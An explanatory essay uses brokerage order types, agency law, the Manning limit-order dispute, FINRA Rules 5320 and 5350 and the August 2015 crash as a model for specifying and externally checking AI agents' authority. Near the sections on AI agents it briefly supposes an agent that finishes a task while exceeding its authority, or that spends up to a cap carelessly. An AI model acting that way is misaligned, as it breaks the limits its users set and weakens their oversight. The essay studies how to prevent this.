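# Bounded discretion in trading orders as a model for specifying AI agent authority

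## Who decides what when a customer places an order

Bounded discretion is the choice one person leaves to another within stated limits. Securities trading has long used it. To buy shares, an investor usually places an order with a broker, a person or firm that trades on the investor's behalf. The type of order determines how much the broker may decide, from almost nothing to the timing, the price or the whole selection of investments. People who hand tasks to AI agents, software that takes actions for its user, have to divide decisions in much the same way. In the United States, many of the rules for brokers come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC oversees.

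Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares of a company called XYZ, and the lowest price on offer is $3.00 a share. Someone has to decide six things before the purchase: which security to trade, whether to buy or sell, how many shares, at what price, when, and on which market, since the same share may trade on several exchanges and private venues. The customer can fix each of these, leave it open, or put a bound on it, which is a limit that an action either meets or breaks.

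The order type largely determines which decisions the customer leaves to the broker. A market order is an order to trade immediately at the best available price. A limit order to buy sets a maximum price, here $3.05. A stop order becomes a market order when the market reaches a stated price, here $3.20. A not-held order gives the broker discretion over price and time. In a discretionary account, the broker may choose the trades without asking the customer about each one.

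| Decision | Market order | Limit order | Stop order | Not-held order | Discretionary account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| Buy or sell | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| Quantity | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Open, but not excessive for the account |
| Price | Open: the market sets it | Bounded: $3.05 or less | Open: the market sets it after the trigger | Open: the broker chooses, within any limit the customer adds | Open |
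| Time | Fixed: at once | Bounded: before the order expires, if the price allows | Bounded: not before the price reaches $3.20, then at once | Open: the broker chooses, by default until the end of the day | Open |
| Market | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Residual discretion is what the broker still has to decide after applying every fixed term and every bound. A market order leaves very little of it, even though the price is open. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a staff bulletin for investors, gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares in which 500 trade at $3.00 and the other 500 trade at a higher price that nobody chose, because too few shares were on offer at $3.00. A not-held order also leaves the price open, but a broker who waits until the afternoon and then pays $3.10 has made a choice, and the customer may want to know why.

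The bottom row is the same for all five arrangements because a customer can direct an order to a particular market under any of them, but none requires it. SEC staff, in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* (2019), which deal with reports on not-held orders, treat a broker as exercising discretion when it picks venues, chooses among trading algorithms or adjusts their settings. They also treat a broker as exercising discretion when it passes orders to a second broker and both know from past dealings that the second should never use a certain venue. This applies even if the first broker attached no instruction to the order, so its discretion may not be visible from the order alone.

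A legal boundary separates the last two columns. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires a broker to get the customer's prior written authorization before using discretionary power, except over price and time when the customer has ordered "a definite amount of a specified security". The requirement therefore depends on which decision the customer hands over, not on the sum at stake. A broker may choose when to buy the million XYZ shares a customer has ordered without written authorization, but needs it to choose which company's stock to buy with $50.

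### Authority and loyalty

A broker who accepts an order becomes the customer's legal agent, and the customer becomes the principal. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* cites an 1896 New York decision that this happens when the client places the order and the broker agrees to execute it. The standard statement of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts give it great weight. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal assents to another person acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and that person consents. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty as well as performance.

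An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wishes it. No express instruction is needed. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the way. In a 2018 case, however, the court held that a tax and estate planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. By the same reasoning, a broker told to buy 1,000 shares of XYZ may choose the exchange but may not buy a competitor's shares instead because XYZ looks expensive.

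Actual authority is therefore wider than the words of the order, and its limits depend on context and on what a reasonable person would infer. This suits a principal who cannot foresee everything, but it makes the limits harder for an outsider to judge, since they have the words and may have little of the context.

A broker has apparent authority when a seller reasonably believes, because of something the customer said or did, that the broker may act for the customer. The customer is then answerable for the deal. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that limits on an agent's authority do not bind third parties who are unaware of them. If the customer introduces the broker to a seller as the person who handles all purchases, but privately tells the broker to pay no more than $3.05, and the broker agrees to $3.20, the seller can hold the customer to the bargain. The customer's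 remedy is a claim against the broker. Privately withdrawing the broker's authority does not end the risk, because apparent authority lasts as long as the seller can reasonably believe in it.

On an exchange, the seller usually never learns that the customer exists, so the seller has no statement from the customer to rely on. The Restatement's separate rule for undisclosed principals has much the same effect. Such a principal cannot rely on private instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the seller would reasonably have assumed had the seller known of the principal. A bound known only to the principal and the agent therefore settles who bears the loss afterwards. To stop the trade itself, someone other than the agent has to know the bound and be able to refuse the order.

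The duties between principal and agent are stricter. The agent must act only within actual authority, follow the principal's lawful instructions, and act loyally for the principal's benefit. Loyalty rules out taking a material benefit from a third party through the position and dealing with the principal as the adverse party. A broker that sells the customer shares from its own stock breaches the second rule unless the customer consents. The agent must obtain that consent in good faith and disclose the material facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course, so a blanket waiver is not enough.

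An agent can comply with every term of an order and still be disloyal. A broker holding the not-held order for XYZ could first buy XYZ for its own account, then fill the customer's order at a price that its own purchase has pushed up. The customer's trade would match the order in security, side, quantity and day, so comparing the two would not reveal the disloyalty. DeMott treats this practice, known as front-running, as competition with the principal and a breach of loyalty unless the principal consents.

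### Checking the agent

The simplest check is to compare the proposed trade with the bound before it is made and refuse it if it falls outside. For example, a trade at $3.05 might pass while one at $3.06 is refused. This check requires a stated bound and a fact available at that moment, but no judgment about the broker. Because it considers one action at a time, it can miss a problem that builds up over many trades, such as forty purchases of 1,000 shares in a month that each look harmless.

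FINRA requires the broker's firm to approve each discretionary order promptly in writing, and to review discretionary accounts frequently to detect trades that are excessive in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account. The order ticket must show any use of time and price discretion. A customer who places not-held orders can ask the broker for six months of data on where it sent them and how they were executed, with exceptions for small volumes.

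A record helps only a reader who knows what to look for. *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (Feikens, 1978) describes an earlier case, *Hecht v. Harris*, in which a 77-year-old widow received a confirmation slip for each trade and a statement every month, and spoke with her broker several times a week. She had nearly all the data but could not judge what it meant. The court held the broker liable for trading the account excessively without explaining the dangers. A review also comes after the money is gone. *Rogue Brokers and the Limits of Agency Law* (DeMott, 2021) argues that agency law responds only once a client suspects a problem, whereas regulators can send expert examiners into firms beforehand.

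Some wrongs, such as the churning the widow complained of, depend on the agent's motive. Under the definition Feikens adopts, a broker churns an account by controlling how much and how often it trades, trading excessively for an account of that character, and abusing the customer's confidence for personal gain. A court can count the trades and add up the commissions, but it has to infer whether the broker traded to earn those commissions or out of a sincere and foolish enthusiasm for the stocks.

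DeMott gives a purer example from the art trade. Auction houses' contracts let them rescind a sale when they determine in good faith that they may be liable to the buyer, for instance because the attribution is doubtful. A federal court held in 1995 that the house must at least genuinely believe in that risk. If two houses rescinded on identical facts and only one believed in the risk, only that house could be right to rescind, though their records might look the same.

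### The question for AI agents

The principal of an AI agent faces the same problem because the user typically states a goal and the agent picks the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent can finish a task and still have exceeded its authority on the way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user has limited the stake and, loosely, the time, but has left open the platform, goods, customers and methods, and the paper concludes that the agent must exercise discretion, as a human agent would. The limits are often not written down in one place, and Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, find that current practice buries them in prompts, runtime policies and the schemas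 that describe a model's tools. Agency law offers concepts more than ready rules, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of its user that cannot be an agent in law. Motive is even harder to judge in an AI agent, because what the agent "knows" remains an open scientific question. *Delegation Rights* (2026) therefore proposes to certify AI agents on whether they complete a task within authorized limits and leave a reviewable record.

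For both brokers and AI agents, the question is whether a principal can write down the agent's latitude so that a checker who does not trust the agent can tell whether the agent exceeded it. The checker could be an auditor, a court or a program that blocks orders. Let *G* be the written grant, *a* the agent's action, and *e* the evidence about the circumstances, from sources that the agent does not control. The latitude is checkable if some procedure *V*(*G*, *a*, *e*) returns "within" or "exceeded" and any two competent checkers who apply it get the same answer.

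For the limit order, *V* only has to compare the price paid with $3.05. The stop order is harder to check. The SEC bulletin warns that some firms and venues trigger stop orders on the last sale and others on quoted prices, so if *G* doesn't specify which, two honest checkers can disagree about whether the broker bought too early. For the not-held order, *V* can confirm the security, quantity and day, but not whether two in the afternoon was a sensible time to buy. For a discretionary account, *V* has to decide what counts as excessive for this particular customer.

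A broker can also stay within the limit and still serve the customer poorly, for example by buying shares at $3.05 when a little diligence would have found them at $3.00. A precise limit can also block a trade the customer would have accepted. A limit of $3.05 prevents the broker from buying 1,000 shares at $3.06, even if the customer would gladly have paid the extra $10.

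## Limit orders and the price bound

A limit order bounds a broker's authority by price. If *L* is the limit and *p* is the price of a trade, the broker has authority to buy only if *p* ≤ *L*, and to sell only if *p* ≥ *L*. In an example from the SEC's proposed rule *Customer Limit Orders* (1994), a customer places an order to buy at $20.25. The broker may pay $20.00 but not $20.26.

The price limit applies to each trade, not to the average. A broker who buys 500 shares at $49 and another 500 at $51 under a $50 limit has paid $50 on average, but had no authority for the purchase at $51. The quantity limit applies to the total, and brokers often fill an order in pieces, so the checker has to add them up. If the customer ordered 1,000 shares and the broker has bought 400, it may buy 600 more. A customer who would rather have nothing than 400 shares can mark the order "all or none".

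The order also specifies how long it stays open. A day order expires at the end of the trading day, while a good-till-cancelled order stays open until the broker fills it or the customer cancels it, though many brokers set a time limit. FINRA's *Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* (Rule 5320) lets brokers restrict orders to normal market hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Eastern Time, unless they agree otherwise with the customer.

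The price bound can change while an order is open. When a company pays a dividend of $1, its shares tend to fall by about $1 on the first day that new buyers won't receive it. FINRA's *Adjustment of Orders* requires brokers to adjust open orders by the amount of the dividend on that day, so a $50 limit on a purchase normally becomes $49. A checker who had only the original order would wrongly approve a purchase at $49.50.

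With these details settled, two competent checkers should agree on whether a trade was within the order, even if it was a poor one. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares with a limit of $50, and the broker buys them from one dealer at $50 while another dealer is offering 1,000 at $48. The trade is within the order, but the customer has paid $2,000 too much. The limit was the worst price the customer would accept, and the broker treated it as the price to pay. An AI agent with a $50 spending cap could do the same in an online shop.

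To detect the problem, a checker needs to know what other dealers were offering at that moment, how many shares they had and whether the broker could reach them. Brokers have a separate duty, called best execution, to use reasonable diligence to find a good price. The customer could instead lower the limit to $48, but would get no shares if the cheaper ones sold before the broker reached them.

The price test also applies only to completed trades, so a broker that never fills the order can't fail it. The best-known dispute over a limit order began with an unfilled order.

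### The Manning dispute

In 1984 the broker E.F. Hutton accepted an open order from William Manning, an experienced investor, to sell 5,000 shares of Genex Corporation at 17 1/8 ($17.125). Hutton was also a market maker in Genex, meaning a dealer that continuously offers to buy and sell a stock for its own account and earns the spread between the two prices. Manning's price fell between Hutton's bid of 17 and its ask of 17 1/2, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission Decision Re* (1988), a notice from the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

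While the order was pending, Hutton sold Genex shares from its own inventory at prices above 17 1/8. The stock then fell, and Hutton never filled the order.

Hutton had an incentive to let Manning wait. If it had bought all 5,000 shares from Manning, it would have paid an eighth of a dollar per share above its own bid, or $625 more in total. It could instead have passed its buyers on to Manning, but then it would have sold fewer of its own shares.

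Quimbee's case summary, *In re E.F. Hutton & Co*, reports Hutton's arguments that Manning knew the firm made a market in Genex, and that the "inside bid", the highest price any dealer was quoting to buy the stock, never reached 17 1/8. Customers in a dealer market ordinarily sell at the dealer's bid, so on Hutton's reading, the order required it to sell once some dealer was bidding 17 1/8. Manning could reply that buyers were already paying Manning's own broker more than 17 1/8 for Genex. The order gave a price but did not specify which of these events obliged Hutton to act.

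The NASD found against Hutton, and in July 1988 the SEC (1988) affirmed the finding. The SEC reasoned that Hutton became Manning's agent when it accepted the order and agreed to obtain an execution. As an agent it was a fiduciary, and "a fiduciary cannot compete with his beneficiary" over the subject of their relationship without disclosure and an agreement to the contrary. The subject here was the execution of the order, and Hutton had competed with Manning for buyers without disclosing its policy of doing so. Manning knew that Hutton was a market maker, but this did not amount to an agreement that Hutton could put its own sales first.

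The principle dates back at least to *Opper v. Hancock Securities*, a 1966 case in which a market maker had sold its own shares above a customer's limit while the customer's order to sell went unfilled. The court found a clear breach of fiduciary duty. The NASD reminded firms of the case in *Fiduciary Obligations of Members When Handling Customer Limit Orders* (February 1985), adding that a firm accepting a limit order takes on an agent's responsibilities even if it completes the trade as "principal", meaning that it buys or sells for its own account. But the notice came out after the events in Manning's case, and Hicks (1990), in *Defining the Scope of Broker and Dealer Duties*, observes that earlier NASD policy statements seemed to support Hutton's view of what a market maker had to do.

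SEC Chairman David Ruder wrote a separate concurrence, and Commissioners Joseph Grundfest and Edward Fleischman each dissented. The sanction was only a letter of caution, but Hutton appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court never ruled on the merits because the case ended in January 1989 with a stipulation of dismissal (Federal Register, 1995). The SEC's decision is Release No. 34-25887, which the NASD's notices of 1988 and 1989 misprint as 25587.

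Hutton never broke the price bound. It sold none of Manning's shares, so a program that blocked every sale below 17 1/8 would have blocked nothing. The dispute was about a conflict of interest, namely whether Hutton should sell Manning's shares or its own first when a buyer appeared. The order didn't address that question, so the SEC had to answer it using agency law.

Critics accused the SEC of expanding brokers' duties. Hicks considers a duty to disclose the policy reasonable, and Hutton itself eventually endorsed it. But the SEC had derived the duty from the word "fiduciary", which Hicks considers too imprecise to determine what a market maker owes a customer. Later rules gradually replaced the general duty with conditions on particular trades.

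### Contracting out by disclosure

The SEC had objected to undisclosed competition, so a firm could read the decision as allowing it to compete with its customers if it told them first. The NASD's *Proposed New Rule Re* (1989), Notice to Members 89-39, included a model disclosure statement for firms. A firm that sent it to each customer would not breach the NASD's conduct rules by trading ahead of their limit orders.

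In the model statement's example, the market is 10 bid and 10 1/4 asked, and a customer places an order to sell at 10 1/8. The firm will try to execute the order only if the inside bid reaches 10 1/8, and in the meantime it may keep selling its own shares at 10 1/8 or higher. It also reserves the right not to match the order with incoming orders from other customers.

The example reproduces the Manning dispute with Hutton's position written into the terms. The terms make the order clearer by specifying what event obliges the firm to act and who has priority until then. But they settle both points in the firm's favour, in a standard document the customer receives on opening an account.

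The NASD's members voted on the proposal and the NASD filed it with the SEC in 1990, but it never became a rule. It was still pending when the NASD published its *Solicitation of Member Comment on Board Action* (1993). Some firms sent similar statements anyway, relying on the exception in the Manning decision. In July 1993 the NASD's board voted to end the practice, and that October the NASD withdrew its filing. Its trading committee believed that most firms that served retail customers and made markets already put their own customers' limit orders first.

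### From disclosure to prohibition

The SEC approved the NASD's ban on 29 June 1994, and it took effect on 7 July. A firm holding its own customer's limit order in a Nasdaq stock could no longer trade for its market-making account at prices that would satisfy the order unless it also filled it. The NASD (1994) declared that the firm's duties "may not be overcome or cured with disclosure". Firms could still refuse limit orders. They could also agree special terms with customers, mainly institutions, if they made the terms clear when accepting the order.

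In its 1994 proposal, the SEC gave a practical reason for going beyond disclosure. Customers could not monitor what they lost through poor or missed executions, so they could not punish a bad broker by leaving. Large institutions could negotiate their own protection, but ordinary investors had little leverage. Manning's case fits this explanation, because a customer whose order goes unfilled cannot tell whether the broker mishandled it or no buyer came.

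The 1994 ban did not cover orders that one firm passed to another, which left a large gap. If a retail broker without its own trading desk sent a customer's order to an outside market maker, the market maker could still trade ahead of it. The SEC proposed its own rule to close the gap, but in May 1995 it approved an extension of the ban by the NASD instead. The extension is commonly called Manning II (NASD, *SEC Approves Expanded Limit-Order Protection Rule*, 1995).

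Herzog, Heine, Geduld, a market-making firm, opposed the extension. Wholesale dealers like Herzog had no retail customers to charge, so the spread was their only income. Herzog argued that if they had to fill limit orders at the prices they traded at for themselves, sophisticated investors would use such orders to trade on dealers' terms without a dealer's obligations. Dealers would then widen their spreads or raise fees, and less sophisticated investors who used market orders would pay. Herzog also predicted that thinly traded stocks would become harder to buy and sell, because dealers could not earn a competitive spread on them, and that small companies would suffer most. In more actively traded stocks, it expected dealers to commit less capital when institutions wanted to trade large blocks.

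The SEC had answered part of this argument when it proposed its own rule. It said market makers were entitled to a profit but could earn it through a commission that the customer could see. It also expected protected limit orders to narrow the effective spread. Both sides were making predictions, and the SEC had asked for specific data on liquidity and dealers' capital. Its point about commissions is stronger than its prediction about the spread, because even if the total cost stays the same, a customer can compare two brokers' commissions but not how often each traded ahead.

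The American Stock Exchange raised a different objection to the 1995 rule, which entitled the customer only to the limit price even if the market maker had got a better price for itself. In the earlier example of a customer with a $50 limit, a market maker that bought 1,000 shares for its own account at $48 had to fill the customer's order, but it could do so at $50 and keep the $2,000 difference. The exchange argued that agency law required it to give the customer the better price.

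### Rule 5320 today

The current rule, FINRA Rule 5320, gives the customer that better price. It took effect in September 2011 and merged the NASD's separate rules on trading ahead of limit orders and market orders (FINRA, 2011). A firm that holds a customer's buy order may not buy the same security for itself at a price the customer would have accepted unless it immediately fills the customer's order, up to the size of its own trade, at the price it got or a better one. The same applies to sell orders. The market maker that bought at $48 now has to sell to the customer at $48 or less.

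The size condition also protects the rest of the order. In an example from the NASD's 1994 notice, a customer wants 500 shares and the firm buys 200 for itself. The firm owes the customer 200 shares immediately and must keep protecting the remaining 300. If the order is all-or-none, the firm owes nothing until it trades at least 500.

Rule 5320 has several exceptions, most recently amended in December 2025:

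| Exception | What the firm may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders and institutional accounts | Trade at prices that would satisfy the customer's order | Written disclosure when the account opens and every year, with a chance to opt in to protection; or documented consent for each order |
| No knowledge | Let one trading unit trade while another holds the order | Effective barriers that stop the first unit from learning of the order; for exchange-listed stocks, disclosure if the market-making desk relies on them |
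| Riskless principal | Trade for its own account to fill a different customer's order | That customer's order came first, the price is the same before fees, and the firm allocates the shares within 60 seconds |
| Intermarket sweep order, which takes quotes on several markets at once | Keep the resulting trades | The customer's order arrived after the firm sent the sweep, or the customer for whom the firm sent it agreed to forgo the better prices |
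| Odd lots | Trade to offset a customer order smaller than the normal trading unit | The order's size |
| Errors | Trade to correct a genuine error | The firm documents the reason |

The exception for large orders still lets firms and customers contract out of the rule. It covers institutional accounts and orders of at least 10,000 shares worth at least $100,000. If these customers receive the disclosure and do not opt in to the rule's protection, the firm may treat their silence as consent. Manning's order was for 5,000 shares worth about $85,600, so today it would qualify for the exception only if the account was institutional.

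A firm can also avoid the duty by offering a better price than its customer, but the rule sets a minimum improvement. For exchange-listed stocks with a limit price of $1 or more, the minimum is one cent. A firm holding a customer's order to buy at $50.00 may buy for itself at $50.01 without filling the customer's order, but it may not do so at $50.001.

Rule 5320 lets an outsider check much of the conflict in Manning's case by comparing two prices. Suppose a customer's order to buy with limit *L* is open and the firm buys for itself at price *r*. If *r* ≤ *L* and no exception applies, the customer must immediately receive shares at *r* or less, up to the amount the firm bought. The checker does not have to decide whether the firm was loyal. Besides the customer's order and the resulting trade, however, the checker needs the firm's own trades, the exact times of the customer's and the firm's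 activity, and sometimes proof of what one trading desk knew about another.

Those records are useful only if they are genuine. In a later disciplinary case that reached the SEC, the NASD found that a trader named Jawitz had entered fictitious limit orders, improperly prevented customers' limit orders from executing, and caused sham trades to appear in reports to Nasdaq. The NASD fined Jawitz $50,000 and imposed suspensions totalling one year.

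## Stop orders and conditional authority

Unlike a limit order, which gives the broker immediate authority to trade within a price bound, a stop order gives no authority until the market reaches the trigger price, and then lets the broker trade at any price.

Investors mostly use stop orders for protection. Someone who owns XYZ at $100 and cannot watch the market all day might place an order to sell if the price falls to $90. Someone who has sold borrowed shares, and so loses money when the price rises, might place an order to buy if it climbs to $110.

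Under a stop order to sell, the broker's authority begins with the first trade at or below the stop price. The broker must then sell promptly at the best available price. The stop price determines when the broker sells but does not set a minimum sale price. A stop-limit order becomes a limit order once triggered, so the broker may sell only at the limit price or higher.

Suppose a customer has 1,000 shares and a stop order to sell at $90. A trade at $90 triggers the order but uses up the last bid near that price, and the next bid is $70. The broker sells at $70, and the customer receives $70,000 instead of the expected $90,000. With a stop-limit order that has a stop price of $90 and a limit of $88, the broker may not sell at $70, so the order stays unfilled. Whether the customer is better off depends on what the price does next.

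| After the trigger fires | Stop at $90 | Stop-limit at $90/$88 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers are bidding $89 | Sells at $89 | Sells at $89 |
| The price drops to $70, then recovers to $95 | Sells at $70 | Sells at about $88 on the way up, if the order is still open |
| The price drops to $70, then to $50 | Sells at $70 | Never sells; the shares are worth $50 |

The limit saves the customer about $18,000 if the price recovers and costs the customer $20,000 if it keeps falling. Many customers probably want a guaranteed sale at $90, but no order can provide that because no buyer has to pay $90.

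A checker can confirm that the trigger fired before the sale and that the broker then sold promptly. The sale at $70 passes both tests, but a sale at $20 would also pass if that was the best bid.

### What counts as the trigger

Whether a $90 sell stop has been triggered can depend on whether the order uses trades or quotations. Suppose XYZ last traded at $92 an hour ago and the best bid has since dropped to $85. The order is still dormant if trades trigger it, but the broker should already have sold if quotations do.

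Under FINRA's older rule, trades triggered stop orders. Some brokers thought quotations could be a better guide to the current price and asked for the freedom to choose, according to a FINRA filing in the Federal Register (2010). The rule that eventually followed, FINRA's *5350. Stop Orders*, allows other triggers, but an order called a "stop order" or "stop limit order" must still be triggered by a transaction at or beyond the stop price. A broker may offer an order triggered by a quotation, but must give it a clearly different label and describe the trigger to the customer before the customer places it. A broker that takes orders online must also post the description on its website.

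If the broker passes the order to another firm or an exchange, it must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses the same trigger. Brokers do not have to accept stop orders, and the rule exempts "not held" stop orders.

This is a useful way to standardise a permission. The parties can still agree on any condition, but a customer who sees the standard name knows which kind of event the broker is waiting for. The definition is still incomplete because it doesn't specify which market the transaction must occur on, whether trades outside normal hours count, or how large a trade must be.

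The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015) describes how the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) settled such details for the stop orders it held itself. Only a trade made after the order reached the exchange could trigger it, and odd lots, trades smaller than the normal unit, did not count. If the day's opening trade was at or beyond the stop price, the stop order joined that trade as a market order. A 50-share sale of XYZ at $89.95 would therefore not have triggered a $90 stop order on the exchange, though it might have triggered the same order at a broker that counted every trade.

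### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the start of trading and then partly recovered. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* summarizes an SEC staff research note on that morning. SPY, the most actively traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, opened at 9:30 a.m. at 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had risen past its opening price by 9:40. It ended the day down 4.2%. Between 9:30 and 9:45, share prices fell at least 10% below Friday's close at over a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 and over two-fifths of those in the NASDAQ-100.

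The stocks of six of the 41 largest companies fell much further, losing more than 20% at their lowest point. Daniel Gray of the SEC staff said at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) that such stocks opened in line with the market and then dropped by as much as 15% or 16% within about a minute.

US exchanges pause trading in a security when its price moves too far too quickly. There were 1,278 of these halts that day, according to an SEC note covered in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a share. About 80% of such products had no halts. More than half of the halts were repeats in the same security, and more than half came while prices were recovering.

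The details that Rule 5350 leaves open would have mattered that morning. According to the NYSE report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), nearly 5% of all securities reached their lowest price of the day before 9:30. A broker that counted those early trades would have triggered stops that another broker left dormant. The choice of market mattered too. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its listed S&P 500 companies, while their shares were already trading elsewhere. A broker watching only the NYSE could have sold a customer's shares at quite a different time from one watching every market.

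A different trigger failed in the opposite way, by not firing. A market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. The index's publisher generally uses prices from each company's main exchange, so until a stock opened on the NYSE, the index still included its closing price from Friday, three days earlier. As a result, the published index never fell more than 5.2% and the circuit breaker didn't fire, although the shares held by SPY had lost 8% on up-to-date prices.

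### How much did stop orders contribute?

The SEC staff found a surge of selling with little regard for the previous day's prices, which is how triggered stop orders behave. NYSE Arca, the main exchange for listed funds, uses an auction to restart trading after a halt. Gray told the committee that for halts while the market was falling, market orders made up more than 90% of the significant imbalances in those auctions. When the market turned, orders with a limit price made up more than 90%.

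But a triggered stop order usually looks the same as any other market order. Most stop orders sit with brokers, who watch for the trigger and then send an ordinary market order to an exchange. NYSE Arca accepted no stop orders. The public data therefore can't distinguish a stop order that a customer placed in June and forgot from a market order that someone placed in a panic at 9:31. Gray said that the staff were still examining non-public data on where the selling came from.

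Wilson and colleagues blame stop orders more directly. Between 9:30 and 10:00, market orders on the NYSE accounted for 6.5 times as many shares as in an average July session, and they conclude that many of these orders "appear" to have started as stops. The exchange could see a significant increase in triggered stops among the orders it held itself, but it could only infer that brokers' orders had started as stops. The NYSE also had some stake in the answer, because critics were blaming its slow openings.

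There were also fewer buyers than usual. In the opening minutes, the number of shares on offer or wanted near the current price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, tested both explanations on 926 exchange-traded funds. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to have a halt as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest drops in available orders were five times as likely to have one as the quarter with the smallest. Gerig and Murphy could not tell from their data which market participants caused either change.

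Dennis Dick, a trader who spoke to the committee on behalf of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, said stop orders and halts were symptoms of a deeper shortage of liquidity. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) reports his view that trading away from public exchanges discourages the limit orders that would cushion a fall. Jamil Nazarali of Citadel Securities, who sat on the committee, disagreed with almost all of this. The evidence fits the explanation that sell orders without a price limit hit an unusually thin market, but it doesn't show what share of those orders were stops.

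The public data also don't show how far below their stop prices customers sold, because a market order from a broker carries no stop price to compare with the sale price. That leaves only anecdotes, which don't establish what was typical. InvestmentNews describes an adviser named Feight whose 15% stops led to 30% losses. On a $100 share, that means a stop at $85 and a sale at about $70. In the NYSE's report, an unnamed market participant mentioned a stop at $40 that sold at $20, apparently as an illustration.

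### Should brokers and exchanges accept them?

The NYSE announced in November 2015 that it would no longer accept stop orders. In its filing with the SEC, it argued that they could worsen volatility and lead to sales far from the quoted price, and that removing them would simplify its rules. It cancelled the remaining orders after the close on 26 February 2016 and has rejected new ones since 29 February, under its *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016).

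Under the same notice, brokers could keep accepting stop orders from their clients. Brokers already held the vast majority of these orders, so the change mostly affected who watched for the trigger. In FA Magazine's *ETFs, Flash Crashes and the Blame Game*, a commentator named LaValle credits the elimination of stop orders, along with two changes to the trading-halt rules, for calmer markets later. The trading-halt changes are the more plausible cause, because most stop orders remained.

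At the SEC committee's meeting, Jeff Brown of the broker Charles Schwab argued for keeping stop orders. Customers with jobs cannot watch prices all day, and a stop order is meant to protect them when they aren't watching. Brown argued that adding a limit doesn't remove the danger, because the price can jump past the limit and keep falling while the customer doesn't know the order failed. Brown also conceded that customers place stop orders, forget them, and find months later that a sudden dip triggered a sale of their shares.

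Kevin Cronin of the fund manager Invesco was more concerned about people other than the customer. Another committee member had said that using a stop order is like changing lanes on a highway, and that drivers should get better warnings of the danger but remain free to do it. Cronin replied that the cars behind end up in the crash too. He did not want to ban stop orders, but the risk to others is a good reason not to treat them purely as a matter of the customer's informed choice.

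FINRA let customers choose between stop and stop-limit orders, but asked brokers to make the choice more deliberate. *Regulatory Notice 16-19* (2016) says brokers should warn customers that the stop price is not guaranteed, that a brief swing can trigger a sale even if the price recovers the same day, and that sell stops can add to a fall in price. It also warns that a stop-limit order may never execute. The notice suggests making stop-limit the default, so that customers have to choose an order without a limit. Brokers could also let old orders expire after, say, 90 days, and prevent orders from triggering near the open and close.

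A ban on triggering stop orders before 9:45 would have kept SPY holders from selling at the low on 24 August. In a crash that continued all day, the same ban would have made them sell later and at a lower price.

### Conditional permissions for AI agents

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, "If the fare to Lisbon goes above $400, buy me a ticket straight away." This is a stop order to buy. If the fare jumps from $390 to $900, the agent can pay $900 and stay within its instructions. The user could add a maximum of $450, but would then have no ticket if the fare jumped past it. Software can at least address Brown's objection that the customer won't know, because the permission can require the agent to alert the user whenever the fare triggers the order but the maximum blocks the purchase.

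Someone also has to check whether the fare meets the condition. If the agent does this and nobody else keeps a record, a checker has only the agent's word that the permission was ever active. A separate service could record the fare and release the authority to buy when the fare passes $400. The permission would have to specify the website, the currency and whether the fare includes baggage, just as a stop order must specify what kind of trade, on which market, triggers it.

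The airline should not know the trigger, because it could then raise the fare to $401 to set off the purchase, or to $900 if it also knew there was no maximum. Stop orders carry a similar risk. A trader who knew that many customers had stops at $90 could push the price down to $90 and buy from them cheaply. The NYSE's rules barred the market makers on its floor from using its systems to find out about customers' untriggered stops.

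A website error could also show a fare of $4,000 for two seconds. A rule modeled on a stop order would count that fare, since a single trade is enough to trigger a stop order. Gerig and Murphy explain that a trading halt, by contrast, begins only if the best quoted price stays at the edge of its permitted range for more than 15 seconds. Stacey Cunningham, the NYSE's chief operating officer, said that prices reached the edge about 5,500 times and only 23% of these episodes led to a halt; in the rest, the price moved back in time.

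Waiting can lose the user money, though. A stock that falls 16% in a minute loses about 4% in 15 seconds. A delay makes more sense for a purchase that the user can't reverse than for one where every second matters.

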